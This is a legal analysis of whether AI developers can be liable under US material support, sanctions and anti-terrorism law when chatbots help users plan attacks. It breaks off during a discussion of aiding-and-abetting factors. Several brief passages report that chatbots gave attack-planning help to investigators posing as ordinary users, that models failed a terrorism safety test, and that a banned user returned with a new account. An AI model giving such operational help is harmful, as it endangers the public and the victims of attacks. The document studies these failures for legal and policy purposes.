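# Material support and incitement law applied to AI model developers

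## How a chatbot's help becomes a legal question

Material support law punishes people who supply terrorists with money, goods or services. In the United States, incitement law determines when speech urging violence loses its constitutional protection. Legislators and judges developed both with human suppliers and speakers in mind. Attackers now also consult chatbots, and victims and prosecutors have begun to ask about the role of the developer, the company that trains the chatbot's model and often runs the service. It could be a bystander whose product a criminal misused, a supplier that must answer for what it supplied, or a participant in the crime.

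The dispute concerns operational help, meaning output that helps a particular user plan or carry out a violent crime. The term excludes general information about explosives or past attacks, as well as opinions, however offensive.

Four incidents illustrate the range. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail went to Windsor Castle to kill Queen Elizabeth II. A companion chatbot had praised his plan, according to a Middle East Media Research Institute study cited in Swindle's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals*. CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say* cites police statements that Matthew Livelsberger, the soldier behind the explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel on January 1, 2025, had asked ChatGPT about explosives and about buying supplies. Guy Bartkus, who bombed a fertility clinic in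 Palm Springs, California, in May 2025, had researched explosives on an AI chat application. McElroy's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026) reports findings by the monitoring group Tech Against Terrorism that a cell aligned with Al Qaeda used ChatGPT for bomb-making research before the deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025.

*“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, published in October 2026 by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in The Hague, counts at least eleven plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. On December 3, 2026, a coalition of state and local prosecutors wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies, urging them to do more to keep people from planning gun violence with their services, according to the Associated Press' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots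 from encouraging gun violence* (2026).

Attackers' use of chatbots is easier to establish than how much the chatbots contributed. The Las Vegas sheriff called the use of AI a "game changer". OpenAI replied, according to CBS News, that ChatGPT had given information already public on the internet, along with warnings against harmful or illegal activity. In legal terms, that reply amounts to arguing that the output was general information and the company was a bystander.

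In the Palm Springs case, prosecutors did bring a material support charge, against a man who had sent the bomber chemicals. The US Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* alleges that Daniel Park shipped Bartkus about 180 pounds of an explosive precursor, paid for another 90 pounds days before the bombing, and spent two weeks at his house, where the pair ran experiments in a garage. *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz, 2025) reports that the two had met in online forums and shared a belief that people should not exist. Federal agents arrested Park in early June 2025, and he died in custody on June 24, before any trial, according to Cliffipedia's *2025 Palm Springs fertility clinic bombing*. The government's announcement mentions the chat application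 only as evidence of what Bartkus was researching three days before Park arrived.

By the government's account, Bartkus got chemicals from Park and information from a chat application, but only Park was charged. Part of the difference is that a bomb needs chemicals, while the information may have been easy to find. Prosecutors could also make allegations about Park's state of mind, because he knew Bartkus and shared his cause, whereas the people at the company behind the application may never have heard of Bartkus.

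### What a developer does and can see

A developer can, however, see some of what its users do. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the controls on ChatGPT. The company trains its models to refuse requests for instructions or planning that could enable violence, while still answering neutral questions about history or the news. Automated tools check prompts, replies and uploaded files, and may warn the user or block a reply, according to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. When the tools flag an account, trained staff read the conversation in context and decide whether to dismiss the flag, ban the user or investigate further. A ban can extend to the person's other accounts, and the company tries to detect attempts to open new ones. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT is also due to start ending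 conversations that show a fixation on violence in late 2026, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several such endings.

The last step is referral to the police. OpenAI wrote in an earlier statement, *Helping people when they need it most*, that it "may refer" a case to law enforcement when reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. By April 2026 it had strengthened the wording to say that it notifies law enforcement when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk. It made more than 200 such referrals between July and September 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company gave no figures for the conversations behind those referrals, the arrests that followed or the referrals in any earlier quarter, so the total shows that OpenAI does refer users to the police but gives little indication of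 how many dangerous users it misses.

All of this leaves records that governments can request. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, government agencies asked the company for the content of users' data 146 times in the first half of 2026 and made another 28 emergency requests. What a company hands over can also be disputed. Rijo reports that in a Brazilian case that began with an OpenAI referral, the suspect's lawyer objected that investigators had received only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's answers. Those answers would be the main evidence in a claim against a developer.

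Developers have limited insight into users' intent, because a novelist, a chemistry student and a bomber can type the same question. OpenAI concedes that automated systems may detect a signal without capturing what the person means by it. Chatbots also don't always refuse dangerous requests. Meyer (2026), in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*, reports that federal investigators posing as ordinary users got help with planning attacks from four of the most widely used chatbots.

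The other gap depends on where the model runs. *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers in the online law and national security journal Just Security, distinguishes three roles. The creator trains a model, the operator trains it and also runs the service, and the integrator builds someone else's model into a product, such as a bank's customer-service chatbot. Operators and integrators can monitor conversations and change how the model behaves with their users. If a model is hosted, whoever runs the servers, whether the developer or a customer, can log its use and cut it off. The developer of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, can't see how others use it after release.

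Monitoring can also create legal risk. 정 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, a Korean lawyer's column, calls it a paradox that a company that screens conversations may bear a heavier responsibility than one that doesn't, because screening makes it appear to control the danger. Whether this holds under American law depends on what the law requires a defendant to have known.

### Crimes, civil wrongs and states of mind

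A single attack can lead to both criminal and civil cases. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes, must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, and can seek fines or, for individuals, prison. In a civil case, an injured person sues, usually for money, and need only show that the claim is more likely true than not. Florida has opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI, while the suits over the shootings at Florida State University and in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, are civil.

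Within each kind, lawyers distinguish primary from secondary liability. A person is primarily liable for a wrong he commits himself and secondarily liable for helping or encouraging someone else's. A burglar is primarily liable for the burglary, and the friend who drew the floor plan is secondarily liable. A primary claim against a developer would be that the company itself did wrong by building or releasing a dangerous product, while a secondary claim would be that the user committed the wrong and the company helped.

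Most crimes require both an act and a guilty state of mind, and civil claims usually require some degree of fault. American lawyers commonly rank the mental states in four levels, following the Model Penal Code, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute published in 1962. A man who lends a friend his car could be at any of the four levels, depending on what he thinks the friend will do with it.

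| Mental state | What it means | The man who lends his car |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Failing to take reasonable care against a risk one should have noticed | He never checks the brakes, and they fail while his friend is driving |
| Recklessness | Seeing a substantial and unjustified risk and going ahead anyway | He can tell that his friend is drunk, and hands over the keys |
| Knowledge | Being aware of a fact, or practically certain of a result | His friend says he will drive the car to a robbery; the lender does not care, so long as he gets his fee |
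| Purpose | Wanting the result | He lends the car so that the robbery will succeed, in return for a share |

The law treats willful blindness as equivalent to knowledge. If the friend turns up with a mask and a crowbar and starts to explain, and the lender cuts him off with "Don't tell me," the law treats the lender as if he knew. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the Supreme Court set two conditions for willful blindness. The defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Failing to look is not enough, so a developer that never built a monitoring system may be careless without being willfully blind. A developer that told its reviewers to stop reading a particular account because of what they were likely to find would face much greater legal risk.

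The level of fault required depends on the claim. Ordinary negligence suits require only the lowest level, while criminal aiding and abetting requires one of the highest. Just Security describes the usual requirement for aiding and abetting as an intentional act that furthers the crime, done with the purpose of seeing it succeed.

Recklessness lies between knowledge and negligence, and prosecutors have tried using it against makers of dangerous products. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people, arguing that executives knew of the flaw and put savings ahead of safety. The jury acquitted the company. Just Security's guide compares that result with *People v. Knoller*, in which a California jury convicted a woman of second-degree murder after her dogs killed a neighbor. She had ignored repeated warnings and around thirty incidents in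 which the dogs had threatened people or other animals or slipped out of control. The guide suggests that the equivalent for a developer would be receiving repeated, credible warnings that people were using its model for specific, imminent and serious harm, then choosing to leave out feasible and widely recognized safeguards.

Much of the difficulty with chatbots comes from an ambiguity in the word "know". Every large developer knows that some fraction of its users are dangerous, just as a carmaker knows that some of its cars will carry robbers. For most users, though, nobody at the company knows whether that person is planning a specific attack. Yet the model's output can be as closely tailored to one person's plan as a human accomplice's advice. A human accomplice who gives such help also has the guilty mind, but when software gives it, any guilty mind must be found among the developer's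 staff, who may never have seen the conversation.

### The four standard cases

The legal concepts are easier to compare when each is applied to the same four cases. The cases differ mainly in what the developer knows or wants.

In the *unknown user* case, a person whom no system has flagged asks a hosted, general-purpose model for help with an attack, gets operational help and carries out the attack. The company knows only that such things happen. On the public facts, the Las Vegas and Palm Springs attacks look most like this case, though in both a defendant would dispute whether the model's output went beyond general information.

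The *flagged user* has already come to the company's notice. Its systems detect violent content and staff ban the account, but the user opens a new one and later carries out an attack. This happened in the Tumbler Ridge case. According to 정, OpenAI banned the future attacker's account in June 2025 without telling the police, and eight people died in the attack the following February. *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the attacker had opened another account. OpenAI had a warning about one person, but it did not necessarily know of a plan, and it may not have known that the new account belonged to the same user.

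In the *known organization* case, staff know that an account belongs to a designated organization, a group that the US Secretary of State has listed as a foreign terrorist organization, and they leave the account open. Such groups do use chatbots. ICCT cites a Cambridge University project in which militants of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, told interviewers that chatbots regularly helped them with weapons and tactics. The case assumes that staff know who the customer is, but not that they know of any particular attack or that the answers concern violence. The group might be using the model to translate its correspondence.

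Finally, the *purpose-built model* is one that its developer has tuned for extremists and marketed to them. The user's identity matters less here because the product itself is evidence of the developer's purpose. Just Security compares two prosecutions that indicate what such evidence looks like. Staff at Backpage, a classified-advertising site, edited prostitution advertisements to disguise them and coached customers on getting past the site's own moderation, and a jury convicted three of its officers. FedEx carried parcels for illegal online pharmacies, allegedly after repeated official warnings, but on the same terms as for everyone else. The government dropped that case four days into the trial. The guide identifies three differences: how detailed the help was, whether it mainly served criminals, and how far the company had shaped its business around them. The purpose-built model resembles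 Backpage on all three. A general-purpose chatbot resembles FedEx on the last two, but on the level of detail it can look more like Backpage, although no employee tailored the help.

Whether a developer is liable in any of these cases depends on several areas of American law, not on a single statute. The material support statutes concern what a defendant supplied and to whom. Aiding and abetting requires culpable help with another person's wrong, incitement concerns what speech urges and how soon, and negligence concerns what a careful company would have done. A developer who is not liable under one of these may be liable under another on the same facts, so each has to be considered separately, beginning with the charge prosecutors chose for Park.

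## The material support statutes

Title 18 of the United States Code contains two material support crimes. Section 2339A makes it a crime to help with a terrorist crime, regardless of who commits it. Section 2339B makes it a crime to help a designated foreign terrorist organization, even when the help is not for a terrorist crime. Bartkus did not act for such an organization, so prosecutors could charge Park with material support only under section 2339A.

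### Help with a crime

Section 2339A dates from 1994. As printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, it applies to anyone who provides "material support or resources" while "knowing or intending" that someone will use them to prepare for or carry out a listed crime, or to conceal an attacker's escape. It also covers disguising the source or nature of the support.

The statute applies to companies as well as individuals. *Terrorist Material Support* (Doyle 2023), an overview written for Congress, explains that federal law generally holds a corporation responsible for crimes its employees commit within the scope of their jobs and for its benefit. The statute does not define "provides", and courts have given the word its ordinary meaning, to supply something. A company that runs a chatbot supplies something to every user, so a prosecutor would have little trouble proving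 this element.

Section 2339A is limited by its list of crimes, which includes destroying aircraft, taking hostages, using biological or chemical weapons, killing federal officials and bombing property used in interstate commerce, but not ordinary murder. Bombing a fertility clinic is clearly covered, but a shooting on a university campus by someone with no foreign ties probably isn't, unless a victim is a federal official. Section 2339A may therefore not apply to the Florida State University shooting, however much ChatGPT helped the gunman.

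"Knowing or intending" covers the two most culpable mental states. Doyle reads the section as requiring the supplier to know or intend that the support will serve a specific terrorist offense, so a supplier who merely runs that risk is not guilty. The offense need not happen, because the section also punishes attempts and conspiracies. If the police had arrested Bartkus on his way to the clinic, prosecutors could still have charged Park.

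The maximum sentence is 15 years in prison, or life if anyone dies. An organization faces a fine of up to $500,000, or twice the gain or loss from the offense if that is more. A $500,000 fine is trivial for a large AI developer, but a fine of twice the loss from a major bombing might be significant. Individual employees would serve any prison terms.

### Whether a chatbot's answer is support

Both sections define support as "any property, tangible or intangible, or service", with examples ranging from money and lodging to explosives and transportation. The definition excludes only medicine and religious materials. The most relevant terms for a chatbot are "service", "training" and "expert advice or assistance".

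Congress added "service" to the definition of material support in 2004 but never defined the word. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the leading case on section 2339B, the U.S. Supreme Court used dictionary definitions, including "an act done for the benefit or at the command of another". A hosted chatbot easily fits that definition, because the company's servers do work at the user's request, often for a subscription fee. On this reading, the account itself is the service, and a prosecutor need not show that any single answer was dangerous.

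The statute defines "training" as teaching "designed to impart a specific skill", as opposed to general knowledge. A lesson in wiring a detonator would qualify, but an account of how terrorists have used car bombs would not. The word "designed" is hard to apply to an AI model. A model that walks a user through a procedure, corrects his mistakes and checks his understanding is teaching by any ordinary standard, but nobody at the company planned the lesson. The statute leaves a court free to look only at what the answer does or to require a human designer.

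The material support statutes define "expert advice or assistance" as "advice or assistance derived from scientific, technical or other specialized knowledge". The definition does not require the adviser to be a person or an expert. An answer about reaction temperatures derives from technical knowledge whether a chemist or a model wrote it.

After the Las Vegas explosion, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had given information already public on the internet. That is only a partial defense under these definitions. The plaintiffs in *Humanitarian Law Project* wanted to teach international law, which is also public, and the Court still classed their lessons as training in a specific skill. The better defense is that an answer was general, but models don't reliably keep their answers general. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that three in five models failed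 a terrorism safety test by Tech Against Terrorism. In many cases, a prosecutor could probably show that the output was support, but would find it much harder to prove what the company knew.

### Help to a group

Congress passed section 2339B in 1996, on the theory that money and other resources are interchangeable. If a donor pays for a group's clinic, the group can spend its own money on weapons. The findings printed with the statute in the U.S. Code describe foreign terrorist organizations as so tainted by criminal conduct that "any contribution" to them facilitates that conduct. The section therefore applies regardless of what the support is for.

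Under section 2339B, the defendant must know that he is providing something to the organization, and must also know either that the Secretary of State has designated it or that it has engaged in terrorism. He need not want or expect violence. Doyle describes groups that the defendant knows to be engaged in terrorism as a second class of forbidden recipients, alongside the designated ones, but the Supreme Court wrote in 2010 that the section applies only to designated organizations. On the Court's view, a defendant who knows of a group's terrorism need not know that it has been designated, but the group must in fact be designated.

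| | Section 2339A | Section 2339B |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the support | Anyone | A designated foreign terrorist organization |
| What the support is for | A crime on the statute's list | Anything, including lawful work |
| What the defendant must know or intend | That someone will use the support for a listed crime | That the group is designated, or has engaged in terrorism |
| Longest prison term | 15 years, or life if someone dies | 20 years, or life if someone dies |

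A defendant can't argue at trial that the Secretary was wrong to designate the group. Only the organization can contest the designation, and it must do so in the federal appeals court in Washington. A defendant who dealt with an undercover agent posing as a terrorist can still be convicted of attempt, which carries the same maximum penalty as the completed crime. The section also applies abroad and covers, among others, foreign offenders later found in the United States, so a developer based in Paris or Beijing is not automatically beyond prosecution.

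Section 2339B requires a financial institution that discovers it holds a designated organization's funds to freeze them and report them to the Treasury, or face a civil penalty of at least $50,000. A software company that discovers a designated organization among its customers must stop providing the service, but the section doesn't require it to tell anyone. The Attorney General can ask a court to order a supplier to stop, which the government might prefer to a prosecution if a developer refused to close an account.

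### *Humanitarian Law Project*

Most material support is money, equipment or recruits, and raises no free speech question, but a chatbot supplies words. In *Humanitarian Law Project*, the Supreme Court considered whether Congress can punish people for supplying words to a designated organization.

The plaintiffs were two US citizens and six American organizations. Among them were the Humanitarian Law Project, a human rights group, and its president, Ralph Fertig, a retired administrative law judge. They wanted to work with the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which had fought a long insurgency in Turkey, and the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam (the "Tamil Tigers"), a separatist group in Sri Lanka. Both had been on the State Department's list since 1997. The plaintiffs proposed to teach PKK members to settle disputes peacefully through international law and to petition the United Nations,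 and to campaign politically for Kurds and Tamils. Fearing prosecution, they sued in 1998 to establish that they could legally do all this, and the case took twelve years.

The plaintiffs in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* lost by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts first rejected their argument that the government must prove an intent to further terrorism when the support consists of speech. Congress had required knowledge of the group's character, he wrote, and could have required intent as it did in neighboring sections.

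On the First Amendment, Roberts agreed with the plaintiffs that the law regulated their speech because of its content, and that the government therefore needed a stronger justification than it would for a rule about conduct. He found one in the nature of the groups. Training the PKK in peaceful negotiation could help it buy time to rearm, and teaching it to petition for relief could bring it money. Any support could lend a group legitimacy and strain U.S. relations with the countries it attacks. Elena Kagan, who argued the case for the government, had made a similar point at oral argument, saying that "when you help Hezbollah build homes, you are also helping Hezbollah build bombs" (quoted in Douek 2025, *The Long Online Shadow of the Material Support Law*).

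The ruling depends on the distinction between coordinated and independent speech. The plaintiffs could join the PKK, praise it and argue its case before the United Nations, as long as they acted on their own. The statute covered only speech "to, under the direction of, or in coordination with" groups the speaker knows to be terrorist organizations. The plaintiffs asked whether any communication with any member would count as coordination, whether a formal relationship was required, and what would happen if an intermediary was involved. Roberts called the questions hypothetical and declined to answer them. He also limited the holding to the forms of support before the Court, and wrote that the Court did not suggest Congress could extend the ban to domestic organizations.

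Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Sonia Sotomayor, thought the line between independent and coordinated advocacy was arbitrary. If the concern was that advocacy gives a group legitimacy, he wrote, an independent advocate probably gives it more than one who takes instructions. The freedom to speak independently was also of little use to a teacher, who can't organize a class for a group without coordinating with it. Breyer would have allowed punishment for protected speech only if the speaker knew or intended that it would help the group's terrorism, and he would have counted willful blindness as knowledge.

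Breyer's dissent would still protect a developer less than it first appears to. His objection concerned political speech and teaching. His examples of support that a group really could divert to violence were money, food and "computer training", and later computer programming. Neither the majority opinion nor the dissent would protect a model that writes software for a designated organization.

Douek's criticism is broader. The majority treated speech to foreign groups as a matter of foreign affairs, separate from domestic debate. She argues that this separation has failed online, where platforms remove lawful political content partly because they fear the statute. Her argument bears on whether the Court should narrow the rule, but for now a developer's lawyers have to work with the existing one.

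### A service open to everyone

A public chatbot doesn't fit neatly on either side of the Court's line between coordinated and independent advocacy. Its output resembles coordination because it goes directly to the person who asked and follows his instructions more closely than any lecture by Fertig would have. But the company's only relationship with the group is the one it has with every customer, and nobody on its staff has made any agreement with the group.

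A publisher who sells a chemistry textbook in shops has provided nothing to Hezbollah in particular, even if a Hezbollah engineer buys a copy. But if the publisher knowingly ships a crate of the books to Hezbollah's offices, the sale looks like support. An account with a model developer is more like the crate, because it gives one customer a continuing supply that the developer can cut off. Until the developer learns who that customer is, however, it lacks the knowledge that section 2339B requires. For a service open to everyone, the knowledge requirement therefore mainly limits liability in the way the Court expected coordination to.

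Once the company knows that its customer is a terrorist group, it would struggle to defend itself by arguing that it offers the same terms to everyone, because Section 2339B has no exception for ordinary commerce. It might still raise a First Amendment defense, since the Court left future cases open, but selling a service to a terrorist group is less sympathetic than teaching human rights law.

A group acts through its members, but a member may also use a chatbot for his own purposes. If a PKK fighter asks for help with his daughter's homework, it is still unclear whether the service is to the PKK or to him. The section forbids support "to a foreign terrorist organization", which suggests that the use must have some connection with the group's affairs. Roberts declined to answer a similar question about "any member", and it matters much more when millions of individuals open accounts in their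 own names.

### The four cases under both sections

The *known organization* case is the strongest one against a developer. Section 2339B requires only that the developer knowingly provide a service to a designated organization, and here staff know that the account belongs to one and leave it open. It makes no difference that the group uses the model only to translate letters. Even answering medical questions would be risky, because the statute's exception covers medicine but not medical help. In *United States v. Farhane* (2011), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a doctor who had promised to treat wounded al Qaeda fighters. The developer's best defense would be to dispute the facts, by arguing that the account belonged to an individual or that the employees who knew were too junior for their knowledge to count as the company's. Section 2339A would add little unless staff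 also knew of a planned attack.

The liability of a *purpose-built model*'s developer depends largely on what the model was built to do. If the company tuned a model to plan bombings and sold it to people who wanted to carry them out, section 2339A fits well. "Intending" covers a supplier who wants the crimes to happen, and the government can charge an attempt even if no customer succeeds. A defense lawyer would reply that a general hope for violence is not an intent to support a specific offense, so evidence about particular customers would help the prosecution. If the model only writes extremist propaganda, the section probably doesn't apply, because writing propaganda is not a listed crime. Section 2339B applies only if a designated organization is among the developer's known customers, so it doesn't cover sales made exclusively to unaffiliated American extremists.

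The *flagged user* case is harder to prosecute than the headlines suggest. OpenAI banned the future Tumbler Ridge attacker's account, which is close to the opposite of knowingly providing support. The attacker's later account might count as the act of providing support, but the company would have had to know who was using it and what that person meant to do. Section 2339A would apply much more readily if reviewers read a concrete plan to bomb a building, understood that it was real and left the account running. Section 2339B does not apply unless a designated organization is behind the user.

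The *unknown user* is the weakest case for prosecution. Both sections require knowledge of a crime or a group, and no one at the company knows of either. Section 2339A concerns knowledge that someone will use the support in question for a listed crime. A prosecutor might argue that a developer with hundreds of millions of users meets this requirement because it is practically certain that some will plan attacks. By that reasoning, telephone companies and map services would also be committing felonies, because they know statistically that some of their customers are terrorists.

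Many attackers admire a designated group without belonging to it. Helping a man who watches Islamic State videos and decides alone to build a bomb is not the same as helping the Islamic State. Congress recognized this difference in its definition of "personnel", which excludes people who act "entirely independently" of a group to advance its goals. Doyle cites a civil case with similar reasoning, *Crosby v. Twitter* (2019), over the massacre at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando. The victims alleged that the Islamic State had used social media to recruit Americans, but the court found no allegation of a direct connection between the platforms and the gunman.

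The result changes if the attacker takes orders from a terrorist group. Doyle describes a 2020 decision in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of a defendant named Hendricks, partly on evidence that he communicated with Islamic State members and took direction from them. A developer that served someone like Hendricks could be serving the group, provided it knew of the connection. The New Delhi bombers belonged to a cell "aligned" with Al Qaeda, and whether that made them part of Al Qaeda would depend on contacts that a chatbot company would rarely see.

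### More forbidden recipients

The known organization case is also becoming easier to imagine because more organizations have been designated. To designate one, the Secretary of State must find that it is foreign, that it engages in terrorism or retains the capacity and intent to do so, and that its activity threatens US nationals or national security, which the statute defines to include US economic interests. The Secretary consults the Treasury and the Attorney General, and the group has 30 days to seek review in court. A customer's status can change abruptly. For example, the State Department's designation of the Sudanese Muslim Brotherhood (2026) took effect as soon as the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, published it, and it covered several aliases, including three spellings of one brigade's name.

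The first list of foreign terrorist organizations, in 1997, had 30 groups, and it grew slowly for years. The military news site Task & Purpose counted 18 designations in the decade before President Trump's second term, with none between December 2021 and his return, and 19 in 2025 alone (Nieberg and Schogol, 2025). The increase began with an executive order on cartels that Trump signed on his first day back in office. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Foreign Terrorist Organization (FTO) List*, the first eight designations under that order took effect on February 20, 2025. They included the Sinaloa cartel and the gangs MS-13 and Tren de Aragua. In November 2025 the State Department moved against European antifa groups, including Germany's Antifa Ost (The Washington Times, 2025).

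Verza (2026), in *Trump list of US-designated 'foreign terrorist organizations' in Latin America grows*, points out that the terrorist label once belonged to groups that use violence for political ends, and that the administration applied it to criminal gangs to put pressure on them and on anyone it sees as aiding them. Verza counted 22 designated groups in Latin America and the Caribbean as of November 13, 2026. Groups seldom come off the list. The National Counterterrorism Center's *FTO Logos and Emblems* (2026) still included the PKK in July, along with the Tamil Tigers, whom the Sri Lankan army defeated in 2009.

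Cartels may matter more to developers than jihadist groups do, because cartels keep accounts, route shipments and buy chemicals, and their requests to a chatbot can look like any other company's. Knowingly helping a designated cartel with a spreadsheet is material support under section 2339B. Prosecutors are also using the new designations. The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) counted at least 56 announced criminal cases since January 2025 that involved allegations of material support to a designated organization.

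Knowledge could be harder to prove with a cartel than with a group like Al Qaeda. An employee may know that a customer works for a cartel without knowing that the State Department has designated it. The government could then try to prove that the employee knew the cartel engaged in terrorist activity. The definition of that term includes assassination and some hostage-taking, but it excludes the use of guns and explosives for "mere personal monetary gain", an exclusion a cartel's lawyer would cite.

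### Sanctions without proof of knowledge

Developers who fall outside both criminal sections can still violate economic sanctions. The main statute is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the president restrict dealings with foreign persons during a declared national emergency. Under an executive order issued after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the State and Treasury departments name "specially designated global terrorists". Americans may not provide them with funds, goods or services without a license. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) maintains the sanctions list and enforces the rules.

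The sanctions list and the State Department's list of terrorist organizations overlap but are not the same. In January 2026, the government designated the Lebanese Muslim Brotherhood as a foreign terrorist organization, while the Treasury put the Egyptian and Jordanian branches on the sanctions list (Rubio, 2026, *Terrorist Designations Of Muslim Brotherhood Chapters*). That November, the Treasury sanctioned two Guatemalan drug trafficking groups, Los Mendoza and Los Huistas, while the State Department designated a third, Los Lorenzanas, as a foreign terrorist organization (Nagle, 2026, *Treasury and State Department Designate Three Guatemalan Drug Trafficking Groups as Terrorists*). On those designations, knowingly giving Los Lorenzanas a chatbot account could be a crime under section 2339B, while giving one to Los Huistas would be a matter of sanctions law.

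A criminal sanctions conviction requires a willful violation and carries up to 20 years in prison. OFAC can impose civil penalties even on a company that didn't know it was dealing with a listed person. In 2025 the maximum civil penalty was $377,700 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. In practice, OFAC reduces penalties for companies that screen their customers and report their own mistakes. Microsoft agreed in 2023 to pay OFAC about $3 million over software and related services that had reached sanctioned customers, partly because resellers had passed on incomplete information and partly because Microsoft's own screening had missed some names.

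Congress has barred the president from using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 to restrict trade in "information or informational materials", whatever their format. The statute's examples include publications, films and news feeds, and a developer could argue that text from a chatbot also qualifies. In 2020, federal judges in Washington and Philadelphia read the exemption broadly when they blocked restrictions on TikTok, partly because the app carries informational materials.

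The argument is weaker for hosted access to a model. Those judges protected videos that users had made and wanted to share. OFAC's regulations typically limit the exemption to works already complete at the time of the transaction, and exclude work done to order. A chatbot's answer doesn't exist until the customer asks for it, and a subscription buys computing as well as text. Hosted access therefore looks more like a service than a publication, at least as OFAC understands the terms. No court appears to have decided the point, and a developer would be unwise to rely on the exemption for a customer on the list.

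Suppose a sanctioned trafficker pays for a chatbot subscription with a card in his own name, and no one at the company notices. The company has not violated section 2339A or 2339B, because both require knowledge. OFAC could still open a civil case, and would probably first ask why the company hadn't checked the name.

### Prosecutions so far

As of early December 2026, no prosecutor appears to have charged an AI developer under section 2339A or section 2339B. The nearest thing to a test is Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI over the university shooting. *Florida Weighs Criminal Liability for Developers* (Ramsden and Loring, 2026) describes the investigation as one of the first public attempts by a state to explore a developer's criminal liability for a user's violence. The investigation can't lead to a charge under either section, because only federal prosecutors can enforce them.

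The absence of prosecutions is unsurprising given the elements of the offenses. The attacks that have drawn attention to chatbots mostly involve individuals whom the companies didn't know or had banned, and several involved guns instead of bombs. For a first case, a federal prosecutor would want internal messages showing that staff recognized a designated organization and kept its account open, and no such messages have become public. Neither section lets victims sue, but the Anti-Terrorism Act lets them seek triple damages from those who help terrorists, without waiting for a prosecution.

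## Victims' suits under the Anti-Terrorism Act

The Anti-Terrorism Act (ATA) lets US nationals sue over acts of international terrorism that injure them or damage their business or property, and lets the estates and survivors of those killed sue too. Successful plaintiffs recover three times their losses, plus legal fees. The original act did not mention people who help terrorists, but in 2016 the Justice Against Sponsors of Terrorism Act (JASTA) added liability for any person or company that aids and abets an attack "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". Victims of an attack planned with a chatbot would most likely rely on that provision to sue the developer.

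Congress said in JASTA that it wanted to give victims the "broadest possible basis" for suing those who support terrorists, even indirectly, but the Supreme Court has read the provision much more narrowly than that phrase suggests.

### Which attacks count

The attack must first meet the statute's definition of international terrorism, quoted in *Ashley v. Deutsche Bank Aktiengesellschaft* (2025), a decision of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. It must be a crime that is violent or dangerous to human life and appear intended to coerce civilians or influence a government. It must also occur mainly outside the United States, or cross national borders in its methods, its targets or the places where the attackers operate. For aiding and abetting claims, JASTA also requires that an organization that was on the State Department's list of designated terrorist organizations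 at the time "committed, planned, or authorized" the attack.

Most of the known chatbot incidents fail these tests. The Las Vegas, Palm Springs and Florida State University attackers were Americans who struck in their own country, and no designated organization is known to have planned any of the attacks. The Tumbler Ridge attack took place abroad, but no designated organization was behind it. The New Delhi explosion comes closer to meeting the tests, because Al Qaeda is designated. An American injured there could sue if Al Qaeda had planned or authorized the bombing, but not if the cell merely shared its ideology. A Boko Haram attack on an American might fit best, since that group is also designated and its militants have reported using chatbots.

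The designated group need not carry out the attack itself. In *Atchley v. AstraZeneca UK Limited*, Judge Cornelia Pillard (2026) let a suit proceed over attacks by Jaysh al-Mahdi, an undesignated Iraqi militia, because the plaintiffs alleged that Hezbollah, a designated group, had planned and authorized them. They also alleged that Hezbollah had recruited, trained and armed the militia's fighters.

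Fisch, Junck and colleagues (2026) write in *Litigation Under the Antiterrorism Act*, a law firm's review of recent cases, that the recent cartel designations also expand the risk for companies. But victims of attacks before a cartel's designation have no aiding and abetting claim. Even a later killing may not count as terrorism if the cartel was settling a private score and not trying to frighten the public or a government.

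### The bookkeeper and the burglar

JASTA does not define aiding and abetting, but Congress pointed courts to *Halberstam v. Welch*, a 1983 decision of the federal appeals court in Washington. Bernard Welch killed Michael Halberstam, a doctor, during a burglary. Linda Hamilton, who lived with Welch, kept the books for his trade in stolen jewelry and antiques. She did not know about the burglary or the killing, but the court held her liable for Halberstam's death. She knew that Welch was doing something illegal at night, and violence was a foreseeable result.

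*Halberstam* sets out three elements:

1. The person whom the defendant helps must commit a wrongful act that causes an injury.
2. When giving the help, the defendant must be generally aware of playing a role in an illegal activity.
3. The defendant must knowingly and substantially assist the main wrong.

Judges use six factors to decide whether the help was substantial.

| Factor | Hamilton | A chatbot that helps with an attack |
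|---|---|---|
| Nature of the act | Burglary for profit, which depends on selling the goods | An attack that may or may not depend on technical advice |
| Amount of help | Regular bookkeeping and paperwork | Anything from one general answer to detailed coaching |
| Presence at the scene | Absent | The developer's staff are absent |
| Relation to the wrongdoer | Partner at home and in business | One customer among millions |
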